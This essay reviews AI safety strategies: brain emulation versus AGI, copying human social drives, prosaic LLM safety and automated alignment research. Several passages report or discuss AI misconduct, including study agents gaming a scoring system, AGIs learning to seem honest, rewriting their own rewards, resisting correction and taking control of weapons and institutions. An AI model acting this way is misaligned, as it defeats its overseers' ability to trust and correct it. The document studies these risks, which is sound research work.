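The third supposed benefit of emulation is that it would give people more time to react by slowing the take-off, which is the rise from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. Bostrom sees two reasons why emulation might have this effect. Emulations would use computing power less efficiently than AI could, so there might be less of a hardware overhang, meaning a stock of computers already powerful enough to run far more machine intelligence as soon as the software exists. Emulations might also outdo people only in speed and numbers, whereas an AI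 might absorb all the available computers into one better mind. But Bostrom is not sure the take-off would be slower. A slower take-off would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge, and he doubts that would be good.

Eth expects the brain's messy architecture to limit how fast anyone could improve an emulation. He also argues that the first one would not be much of a threat, since there were already seven billion beings with human-level intelligence and none of them had taken over the world. This argument is reasonable for one emulation running at human speed, but weaker for a million copies of the same person working together. Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 27*, doubts that an emulation transition would be slower and thinks there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. At a workshop summarised in Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, a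 speaker likewise suggested that advances in emulation might set off a take-off in ways that AGI would not.

### Counting both transitions

Bostrom's other objection applies even if emulations are fairly safe. People could still build synthetic AI afterwards, and he expects mature AI to be more powerful than emulations because its designers don't have to keep to the architecture of a brain. The world would therefore have to get through the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of AI, whereas if AI came first, it would make emulation obsolete for most purposes and there would be only one dangerous transition.

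The total risk of the emulation-first path is therefore:

total risk = risk from emulations + (1 − risk from emulations) × risk from AI afterwards

Suppose, with probabilities invented for illustration, that AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it comes first. Suppose also that emulations have a 10% chance of causing one, but that a world with emulations handles AI better, which cuts the later risk to 20%. The total risk if emulations come first is 10% + (90% × 20%) = 28%, slightly better than 30%. The second term is multiplied by 90% because it counts only the worlds that survived the first transition. If emulations cut the later risk only to 25%, the total is 32.5%, and AI first is better. The two paths are equally risky when the later risk is about 22%.

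The result also depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. The table keeps the invented 10% risk from emulations and assumes that emulations always reduce the later risk from AI by a third.

| Risk if AI comes first | Risk from AI after emulations | Total risk if emulations come first |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 6% | 15.4% |
| 30% | 20% | 28% |
| 60% | 40% | 46% |

Pursuing emulation first is a bad choice in the top row and a good one in the bottom row. Bostrom therefore concludes that it should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage the arrival of AI without emulations.

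The example so far assumes that people who aim for emulation achieve it, but Bostrom thinks they might produce neuromorphic AI instead. If neuromorphic AI has a 40% risk of catastrophe (also an invented figure), then in the middle row an attempt at emulation would be less risky than AI coming first only if the chance of ending up with neuromorphic AI was below one in six. Eth accepts that a small advantage for emulation disappears if there is much doubt about whether the attempt would succeed. He favours speeding up emulation only if that does not make neuromorphic AI more likely to arrive first.

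### Whether emulated people would handle AI better

Bostrom and Eth both think emulations would probably make the later arrival of AI safer, but they disagree about whether the improvement would be large enough to justify the extra transition.

Bostrom gives several reasons why brain emulation would be safer. Emulations would be faster and more numerous than biological people, which would narrow the gap between an AI and those trying to control it, though he does not give this much weight because the gap could still be wide. If the emulations were also cleverer than most people, they might do better work on safety. They could also have more time for it. If the leading project were six months ahead of its nearest rival, and its emulations were patient, cooperative and ran 100,000 times faster than a human brain, they would experience 50,000 years in that time, all of which they could spend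 working out how to build a safe AI.

This is Eth's main reason for wanting emulation first. He expects the arrival of AGI built from the ground up to be much riskier than the arrival of emulations, so he judges emulation mostly by how it would affect that later transition. If the people chosen for uploading were unusually intelligent and ethical, their emulations would be the ones he would want working on AGI safety. They might still fail, but he thinks biological humans would have been even less likely to succeed.

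He also thinks emulations could help teach an AI human values. An AI might learn what people want by observing them and getting their feedback, but people can supply only a limited amount of this information in a given time. Hanson has estimated that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people, so they could supply far more.

Eth raises the best objection to this himself. In the future Hanson describes, emulations do nearly all the work, and employers copy whichever ones are most profitable. Hanson expects the typical emulation to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, all of which would help with AI safety. He sees weaker evidence that emulations would be more trustworthy and better at coordinating. But selection for profit could outweigh any early effort to choose ethical people, and fiercer competition might lead firms to treat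 safeguards as dispensable. Eth's hopeful case is therefore strongest if a careful group keeps control of the technology for some time. Bostrom's example of the six-month lead has the same weakness.

### A later case against relying on emulations

A 2026 memo on emulation as a safety strategy finds the safety case weak. According to the memo, an emulation has to get right both how neurons pass signals from moment to moment and how they change as a person learns. The signaling seems fairly robust, since patients who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The learning process seems much more delicate. For example, common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and a small difference in a single gene measurably affects how people think.

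An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might therefore talk sensibly and still drift away from the person it copied, somewhat as people can change after taking drugs for a long time. In a bad case, it might be effectively drunk or insane. At least for emulations with such flaws, this undercuts Eth's claim that small mistakes would do little harm, and therefore the premise that an emulation inherits its subject's values. It also makes psychiatric screening less reassuring, because an emulation could pass an interview at first and then change over the following months. The evidence comes from the effects of drugs and genes on living people, since nobody has a human emulation to test.

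The memo also questions whether emulations would be easier to trust than AI. Researchers can see much more inside an LLM than inside a brain, and by the time emulations exist, developers will have spent far more effort on designing and testing AI systems. This weakens the first of the supposed benefits that Bostrom lists, which he already doubted. LLMs are still not transparent, but an emulation could easily be harder to understand because it would contain so much biological detail.

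The author's forecasts weaken Eth's hopes for the second transition the most. The author expects emulations to arrive after AGI, cost far more to run, and think at most about five times as fast as a human brain. At that speed, Bostrom's six-month lead would give the emulations two and a half years of thinking time instead of 50,000. If AGI arrives first, they would also be too late to help with the step Eth wanted them for. A slowdown in AI development could let emulations arrive first, and better computers or simpler models of neurons could make them faster.

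The author thinks an emulation would add little information about human values, because LLMs have already learned a great deal about those values from human writing and researchers can ask living people. This is a stronger objection to Eth's proposal to use emulations as teachers than to his main claim. He wanted emulations because they would care about people, and a system can know what people value without caring about it.

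None of this counts against the premises that builders can copy parts of the brain without understanding them, or that a neuromorphic AI would lack human motives by default. If small errors can spoil the values of a nearly complete copy of a brain, a loose imitation is even less likely to inherit human values.

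## The view that copying human social drives would make AGI safer

Bostrom claimed only that a neuromorphic AI would lack human motives by default, so its builders could still try to supply some. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) suggest starting with the basic drives that make people seek each other's company. They think an AGI modelled on people may need these drives to develop human-like abilities, and that the drives could also lead it to treat people well.

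The four authors use "neuromorphic" for a system that imitates the essential computations of human cognition. Bostrom's category is looser, so the two sides are partly discussing different systems. A team that had identified the essential computations would understand its system better than the builders Bostrom worries about would understand theirs.

### Reasoning by analogy with people

Jilk and colleagues argue that comparing an AGI modelled on human cognition with people is legitimate and necessary. They treat it as an exception to safety researchers' frequent warning against assuming that an AI will think or feel as people do. If such an AGI's desire for company worked as a person's does, for example, what psychologists know about loneliness would be evidence about how it would behave.

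Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI safety, complains that the field has adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism", which assumes that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal. AI systems, unlike animals, did not evolve through a struggle to survive and reproduce. But he accepts that people could build an AI like us, so he can agree with Jilk and Herd about the kind of AGI they have in mind.

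The harder problem is how closely the AGI has to resemble a human. In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth part of his series, Byrnes points out that anything we observe in people would apply to an AGI that was within the human range in every respect, but he is almost certain that it won't be. It probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community, it might have ten times as many virtual neurons as a brain could hold, and its builders will probably copy the drives imperfectly. Researchers would therefore need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and nobody has one. They can use human psychology to decide what to look for in such an AGI, but not to show that it is safe.

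### What the drives are supposed to do

According to a summary on Hugging Face of the 2017 paper, the drives include caregiving, affiliation and cooperation. Like hunger, they would be hardwired and would not depend on concepts or language. An AGI that enjoyed company would spend time with people, learn from them and have a reason to care how they responded. According to the summary, the paper also disputes the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, on the grounds that an AGI's drives would be intertwined with how it thinks.

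Byrnes accepts that intelligence may require an interest in people, but con artists are interested in people too. The drive that makes an AGI competent might therefore do little to make it friendly, and its builders would have to add sympathy separately.

The proposal also includes satiation, meaning that a reward shrinks as the system gets more of what it wants. Suppose an AGI's first paperclip is worth 0.5 to it and each later one is worth half as much as the one before. The first ten are worth 0.999 in total, and all later paperclips together would add less than 0.001, so the AGI would have little reason to turn the planet into paperclips. But satiation rules out only some extreme plans, since the AGI might still go to great lengths to guard the ten it had.

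Finally, Jilk and Herd want the AGI to grow up among people who set it a good example. Byrnes is scathing about the popular suggestion that programmers need only raise an AGI in a loving family. People have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and someone often ends up seriously injured. But he notes that Jilk and Herd avoid this mistake by installing the social drives first. He thinks a family upbringing would probably work under that condition, though he isn't sure it would be necessary. Because the AGI would keep learning after childhood, he expects its drives and the real world to matter more in the long run than its upbringing.

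### The answer to Bostrom

Copying human social drives is an answer to Bostrom's claim that a neuromorphic AI would not have human values. Bostrom also worries that the builders of such an AI might not understand it. The paper argues in reply that neuromorphic AGI is at no special disadvantage here, because the real world is too unpredictable for anyone to fully verify any AGI.

Jilk develops this reply in a later essay, *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*. He thinks *Superintelligence* belongs to a period when researchers still hoped to prove that an AI was safe. If nobody can prove this, he argues, it is better to build the kind of mind that people have thousands of years of experience with, which he calls a "devil you know" strategy. He also thinks an AGI would be safer with many changeable motives, like a person's, because we call someone who pursues one goal without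 mercy a sociopath.

Jilk is right that the lack of a proof counts against every design, and the opacity of LLMs has strengthened his point. But the minds people have experience with live in bodies, grow old and can't copy themselves. That experience would be a good guide to an AGI only where the AGI resembled those minds.

### Whether the motives would last

Even if builders gave an AGI good motives, it might not keep them. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a follow-up chapter by the same four authors, discusses this problem. People learn to value whatever has led to reward in the past, which is why some pursue money or collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry. Engineers could prevent this drift in an AGI by fixing its goals permanently, but its understanding of those goals would still change as it learned. An AGI with the fixed goal of making people happy might act benevolently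 at first and later conclude that the best method was to give them heroin by force.

The paper argues that the human arrangement copes better with this second kind of change, because the values people pick up can outlast the beliefs that led to them. For example, a Christian who loses her faith may go on helping the poor. The paper concludes that imitating human motivation would be easier and safer than writing down a fixed goal.

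Copying human social drives would also create a new risk. Someone who cared only about achieving her present goals would refuse an implant that made every moment ecstatic with no ill effects, because she would stop pursuing those goals. Someone who added up her future pleasure would accept it. An AGI that reasoned the second way might rewrite its own reward system, and then get rid of people so that nobody could interfere. Engineers could try to make it judge every plan by its present goals, but according to the paper, this would probably take too much computing power to do for every thought. The paper suggests reserving the full check for actions, such as editing its own motives.

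Nobody has tested this on anything like an AGI. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $98,400 grant for Herd to study such drift in motives using a model of human decision-making in a highly simplified environment. If motives stayed stable there, that would be only weak evidence that they would stay stable in a system clever enough to edit itself.

### Choosing what to copy

People wage wars and favour their own group, so a faithful copy of human motivation would include unwanted drives. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue that builders should copy selectively. The paper reviews eight ways neuroscience might help with AI safety. The closest to Jilk and Herd's idea is to infer the brain's reward functions by combining evidence from behaviour, comparisons between species and neural networks trained on similar tasks. The paper describes many of the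 eight proposals as embryonic.

The traits they would copy include cooperation and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and want. An article in The Transmitter similarly argues that theory of mind and a grasp of social norms help people understand what an instruction means. An AI with those abilities might do what its users intended when their words were ambiguous.

However, a system could understand what people want without caring about it, and could use that understanding to exploit them. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) raises the possibility that systems designed to model emotion or social cognition could manipulate their users. Theory of mind is easier to sell than sympathy, and builders who copied it without sympathy might make an AGI more dangerous.

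### How good is good enough

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, also wants to judge AGI by comparison with people and animals, but he expects less from it. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that a useful AGI needs autonomy, creativity, its own motives and lifelong learning, and that these qualities would also enable it to deceive and disobey. He thinks the best we can hope for is behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is about what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals.

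That standard works for people partly because each of them can do only limited harm. If an AGI made a million decisions a day and 99.99% of them were acceptable, it would still make 100 unacceptable ones daily, and a single one might be catastrophic. Minai also thinks that any generally intelligent agent needs a drive for self-preservation, and that this drive leads to others, such as dominance-seeking. If he is right, builders could not copy only the agreeable drives. Drexler would disagree, since he sees no reason why a capable problem-solver must share the drives of an animal that evolved to survive.

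Jilk thinks AGI of any kind will probably be uncontrollable, and that a friendly one would have to take control of nuclear weapons and exert some control over human institutions. He hopes at most that preserving humanity remains one of its goals. A planner who wants an AGI to accept correction would regard this outcome as a failure.

### Sympathy and approval as rewards

Jilk and Herd name the drives they want but give no code for them. Byrnes has spent years on that problem, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) he considers how to put two of them into an AGI. He describes four social rewards in people, which he thinks come from closely related brain circuits.

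| | Towards a friend | Towards an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| **The other person feels good or bad** | Sympathy: their pleasure is rewarding and their suffering is unpleasant | Schadenfreude: their suffering is rewarding |
| **The other person feels good or bad about me** | Approval: their admiration is rewarding and their dislike is unpleasant | Provocation: annoying them is rewarding |

A simplified formula covers all four:

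reward = regard × strength × how good the other person seems to feel

Regard is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. With a strength of 0.5, if someone feels bad, at −6, the reward is −3 for a friend and +3 for an enemy. Byrnes would consider fixing regard at a positive value, so that the AGI never had enemies in this sense. He warns that this could have side effects, because a system may need some capacity for spite to simulate what a spiteful person feels.

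Sympathy alone would not be safe. An AGI that wanted only to maximise people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval works against this in people, because it develops into pride in being honest and helpful and in respecting what others want.

To build the two rewards, programmers would have to do roughly the following.

1. They give the AGI labelled concepts of human feelings. The AGI could learn about emotions by watching a great many videos of people, but its concepts would have no labels. Byrnes leans towards having programmers find the concepts inside the trained system and label them. A method closer to biology would give the AGI emotions of its own and have it learn to recognise those.
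2. They make sure the AGI applies these concepts to the people it meets. Existing machine-learning methods can detect faces and voices, and a small reward for paying attention to people would keep it thinking about how they feel.
3. They connect those thoughts to reward. Videos are enough for sympathy, but approval requires somebody who is reacting to the AGI. People would talk to it, set it problems and praise good answers, and the programmers could choose whose praise counted.
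4. They set the strengths. If sympathy is too strong, the AGI pursues bliss at the expense of everything else, and if it is too weak, it has no effect. Byrnes argues that there should be a workable range in between, but he doesn't know where.

Each step could fail. The labels from step 1 will eventually stop matching what the programmers meant, because the AGI will invent technologies and meet situations that nobody labelled. If the programmers keep updating the AGI from the same source, it learns from labels that have become wrong. If they stop, its ideas change until the old labels lose their meaning. Byrnes leans towards continuing to update, though he finds both options hard to accept.

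In step 2, the AGI might sympathise with the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Good detectors would not entirely solve this, because people also stop empathising with someone when ignoring them feels better, and an AGI with similar rewards might do the same.

Step 3 worries Byrnes more. An AGI that gets praise from a supervisor can learn to be honest or to seem honest, and he thinks seeming honest is easier to learn because it predicts the supervisor's reaction more directly. He would therefore rely less on praise and more on pride that grows out of the AGI's own likes and dislikes. People who love wine tend to admire other wine lovers, and may come to take pride in being connoisseurs themselves. Similarly, Byrnes would give an AGI a strong innate dislike of confusion, hoping it would come to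 admire clear thinkers and take pride in finding the truth and sharing it, even with people who didn't want to hear it.

He admits that this resembles his own temperament and that the mechanism seems convoluted. The plan is currently his favourite, though he expects it to fail. It rests on theory and introspection, since nobody has an AGI to try it on.

### Why Herd changed his mind

Herd no longer thinks the approach he and Jilk took in 2017 is adequate, even for a fairly human-like AGI. His first reason is that such an AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are so hard to reverse-engineer, and he cites Byrnes's long and lonely attempt to do it. Byrnes has proposed a circuit, and he suggests that understanding a fifth of the real circuitry might be enough to explain most human social behaviour. That is a hope, and nobody knows whether the remaining part would include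 something essential.

Herd's second reason is that people behave well partly because of the society around them, and an AGI would not be in that position. Even within society, he argues, ordinary people with normal instincts have taken part in slavery and genocide. Some persuaded themselves that the victims weren't really human, and others went along because they feared for their families. Herd had been much more optimistic in the follow-up chapter, where he and his colleagues supposed that most humans with nearly unlimited power would probably use it to make others much better off.

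Byrnes shares this worry. He writes in his notes that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught. A superintelligence could plan lies that nobody would discover, so fear of getting caught would not restrain it. But he decides that fear of others isn't his main motive, since he dislikes being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind, and is happy to annoy people when he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AGI's motives develop in the right way.

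His evidence is thin. He cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed sane and humble through thirty years in power, but he grants that Lee's power was not absolute. Introspection by someone who has never had absolute power doesn't settle the question either. Herd's objection seems stronger to me, because there are many historical examples of power making people worse and none of a person with as much power as a superintelligence might have.

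### Minds that can be copied and sped up

Jilk counts copying and backup among the advantages that would help a friendly AGI protect the world, but they would also multiply its faults. A commenter on his essay imagined an AGI very close to a human mind that would not seem out of place in a mental institution and that produced conspiracy theories millions of times faster than any person could. The commenter added that in a human team, the others can stop a member who tries to make himself king.

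Copies of one AGI would be poor at this because they would tend to share the same weaknesses. If three people each have a 10% chance of agreeing to a terrible plan, and they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 0.1%. Three identical copies with the same information would probably all agree or all refuse, so the chance that all three agree would stay close to 10%. People are not fully independent either, as Herd's examples show, but they differ in ways that copies would not. Builders could vary the drives or upbringing of each AGI, but they would then have more designs to get right.

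Byrnes also expects competition to create pressure to replace generous AGIs with selfish and ruthlessly competitive ones. Doing so would require no new science once developers could adjust the strengths of the drives.

### What this implies about the route

If this view is right, the safety benefit comes from the social drives, so a team that reproduces only the brain's learning methods gets none of it, whether it invented them independently or copied them from neuroscience. Byrnes's notes start from a scenario in which somebody has worked out how the cortex produces intelligence, and the resulting AGI lies and cheats for its reward with no concern for people.

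Jilk and Herd claim that an AGI with the brain's methods could not become intelligent without caring about people. If they are right, independent inventors would have to make it care, whether or not they were interested in safety. Byrnes thinks it would need only an interest in people, which seems more likely given how capable some sociopaths are. In that case, developers in a hurry could leave out sympathy whether they copied the brain or invented AGI independently.

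## The view that today's systems come first, and the evidence on which route is ahead

Byrnes, Jilk and Herd all have safety plans for an AGI that nobody has built. LLMs already exist, so a researcher with an idea for making them safer can test it within days. LLMs may also reach AGI before any other design does. If another design follows, AIs may by then be able to do much of the safety research on it.

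Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the original case for this kind of planning in 2016. He argued that people might build "prosaic" AGI, which could replicate human behaviour without a fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

Some people would rather wait until they know what AGI looks like. Christiano replied that if AGI requires no new ideas, researchers may already know roughly what it will look like. They could fill in details such as the exact architecture later, because most early safety ideas barely depend on them.

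Waiting to learn a detail has a limited benefit, even when the detail matters a great deal. Suppose there are three equally likely architectures, and safety work on one is useless for the others. A researcher who picks one at random has a one-in-three chance of doing useful work, so knowing the answer in advance would make her at most three times as effective. In general, knowing the answer multiplies effectiveness by at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely option. With the illustrative 70% chance that AGI grows out of LLMs, that is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. This is a good argument for starting now, but it concerns the average result, and there is still a 30% risk of having nothing ready.

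Christiano also guessed that an hour of safety work might be ten times as valuable if AGI arrived within 15 years as if it came later. AGI that arrives early is more likely to use existing methods. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance of prosaic AGI soon and an 80% chance of some other design much later. An hour spent on prosaic AGI is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, and an hour on the other design is worth 0.8, so prosaic AGI would deserve more attention even though it was less likely. However, the factor of ten applies to any AGI that arrives early, including a brain-like one that followed a sudden discovery about the cortex.

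The last ten years have supported Christiano on the main point, and a 10% chance now looks low. But he expected developers to train prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, whereas LLMs first learn by predicting text. So even a correct forecast of the route in 2016 could miss an important part of the design.

### Handing safety research to AI

If AI systems can do safety research, people have to solve less of the problem in advance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well current systems can do this research. They built agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten known faults in much smaller language models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals).

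For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and train the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other agents to read. The rules banned agents from using test data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and a monitoring model checked their code before each run.

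The score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one test, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the rest. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

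The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, the researchers collected ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had up to eight hours each but could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The difference in cost is easier to interpret, with people paid $150 an hour and an agent costing about $4 an hour in model fees.

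They also had a weaker model train a stronger one, which is closer to what people would need if they relied on AI to align its successors. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimising for that same audit.

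The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. However, the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

OpenAI has the broader aim of automating AI research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. An automated researcher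 could also speed up capability research. Chen and colleagues worry that safety might improve more slowly than capability, because researchers get feedback on it less easily.

### What AI researchers might get wrong

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that handing alignment research to AI could fail even if the AI never tries to sabotage it. The research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor the AI notice. People would then trust a new system that was not safe. If the AI failed to find a solution, people would at least know they didn't have one. The paper argues that undetected errors are likely because many tasks in alignment research have no clear measure of success, and people find it hard to check the results.

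Chen's team avoided most of this difficulty by choosing faults for which good tests already existed. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to open-ended research. They also did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Brain-like AGI would be a harder case. The agents relied heavily on published work. For the fault of agreeing with users, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, which builds on a technique from 2023. Without the literature survey, they closed 20.7% of the gap on that fault instead of 29.4%, although these figures come from single runs. The literature on making brain-like AGI safe is small, and nobody has comparable tests for it, so AI researchers would have to work out what to measure before they could improve it.

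The hope that AI will do the safety work is therefore much better supported for LLMs than for a later design. It also depends on AI capable of this research arriving before the new design, and on developers giving it enough time to do the work before they build the new system.

### How fast machine learning is improving

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, but the length still rose about fiftyfold in two and a half years.

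METR's tasks have since become too easy. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, a level Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. A model that succeeds half the time is also far from reliable enough to work unsupervised, and tasks with a clear finish are easier than most jobs.

ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether a system can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, according to the Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the Foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra also scored 99.9% with supporting software that used OpenAI's memory-management features,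 but the lower score is fairer to compare with other models' scores.

These results make it harder to argue that LLM-based systems can only handle what they have seen before. They do not show that such systems can run a project for years, and the Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. But on both measures, systems that people can already use have improved a great deal within months.

### Mapping brains and simulating them

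Work on copying brains is also advancing, but it is much further behind. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) assess it by what researchers can record, map and simulate. They count a model as an emulation only if it reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, not just the behaviour. For example, an LLM trained on a woman's diary might write convincingly in her style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up.

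The table gives the position in 2025 for the five species they cover.

| Species | Neurons | Connectome | Best simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, with about ten datasets | Worms with simulated bodies that reproduce basic behaviours |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; checking continues | Simulated fish that respond to moving scenes as real ones do |
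| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Whole-brain models that predict activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, mostly unchecked | Detailed models of parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 cells fully checked | Very large networks of simplified neurons, without a real connectome |

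According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's and 30 million times the volume.

Brain mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The mouse figure is in line with a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate described in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, which put imaging at $200–300 million and the human work of checking the traced neurons at a further $7–21 billion.

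AI can take over much of that checking. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a preprint on PATHFINDER, a system that reportedly made checking 84 times faster on high-quality images. If results like this hold up elsewhere, progress in machine learning will also make human connectomes achievable sooner.

A connectome alone does not reveal how each neuron behaves, so researchers also need recordings, which are harder to improve. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual neurons apart, even in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues think current and near-future technology cannot do this in people. Researchers would have to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then apply those rules to a human connectome. MxSchons GmbH's *Press & Media* summary of the report identifies experimental data as the main bottleneck, ahead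 of hardware and algorithms.

Some simulations already have as many neurons as the human brain. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated the connections from brain scans divided into three-millimetre cubes, each holding a huge number of neurons. Computers can therefore handle a network of that size, but the simulation does not copy anyone's brain and is not evidence that a human emulation is close.

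### When emulation might arrive, and what it would cost

The 2026 memo that expects emulations to arrive after AGI relies on a forecast by Schons, who suggests that the first human brain emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. He considers this optimistic, makes it conditional on success with a much smaller brain, and allows another 20 to 50 years for error. The memo adds that such an emulation might be unable to learn or form memories, because most current models keep connection strengths fixed.

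The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. At $2 per chip per hour, running it would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The author used an AI model for many of the calculations, so they are worth checking against the 2025 report.

The memo's memory estimate of 3–5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) holds up well. Zanichelli and colleagues give 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron for a simulated mouse, which comes to 1.3–2.6 petabytes for the human brain's 86 billion neurons. The memo says that including long-term learning would roughly double the memory for each connection, raising the total to about 2.6–5.2 petabytes.

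The memo's chip count fits less well. According to the memo, the count depends on memory, and each chip holds 80 gigabytes. At that size, 3 petabytes would take 37,500 chips and 5 petabytes would take 62,500, so most of the memo's range is too low unless programmers can compress the data. The memo also assumes 170 trillion connections between neurons, while the 2025 report gives 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. At the top of that range, an emulation would need about six times as much memory.

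The memo also says that 20 microscopes took about four years to scan a mouse brain, but nobody has done this. The Wellcome Trust estimated that it would take 20 microscopes about five years, which would make the memo's figure for scanning a human brain about a fifth too low.

All these corrections would make emulation slower or more expensive, so they do not weaken the memo's conclusion. The bigger uncertainty is how much biological detail an emulation needs. A 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom put the computing requirement between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call it "radically uncertain". The memo assumes a moderately detailed model with five parts per neuron, but some researchers think an emulation might need hundreds per neuron.

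Even after AGI, emulation would take about another year by the memo's estimate, because neurons grown for experiments need months to mature and technicians would still have to prepare, slice and scan tissue. The memo's most optimistic estimate is about six months.

### Why brain-like AGI could arrive much sooner

None of this settles when somebody might build a brain-like AGI. Its builders would need only the brain's learning methods, not the connections one person has built up over a lifetime, so they would not have to scan anyone's brain.

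They also would not need to understand everything the brain does. Byrnes points out that part of the brain determines which muscles contract when a person vomits, which an AGI doesn't need. He doesn't expect anyone to understand the brain's whole algorithm until after superintelligence exists.

Byrnes argues that the essential part must be fairly simple, because people can learn rocket engineering. Evolution could not have prepared the brain for rockets or anything very similar, so it could only have supplied a learning method that relies on very general facts, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are often made of other things. He doubts that a method with such general assumptions could be impossibly complicated.

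One reader objected that reality usually has a surprising amount of detail. The reader suggested that the genome's instructions may be so compressed that people would find them very hard to work out, and that processes in the cell or the womb may supply parts of the algorithm. Byrnes replied that the genome also designs the machinery for those processes, so its size still limits how complicated the design can be. His argument is more plausible because he doesn't expect researchers to find the algorithm by reading the genome, but even a short algorithm can be hard to discover. The rocket example shows that the brain's method is general, but it is weaker evidence that researchers will find that method soon.

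The memo identifies the rules by which the brain's connections change over hours and days as the most uncertain part of emulation. Researchers cannot watch individual connections change throughout a living brain, because the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. Brain-like AGI depends on learning, so anyone who tries to build it by copying the brain's learning methods might run into the same gap.

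However, they would have more ways around it. An emulation has to change as its subject would have changed, or it becomes a different person, whereas an AGI only has to learn well, so its builders could use any learning rule that works. They might infer one from a rough description of what the cortex does, or find one through machine learning without looking at a brain.

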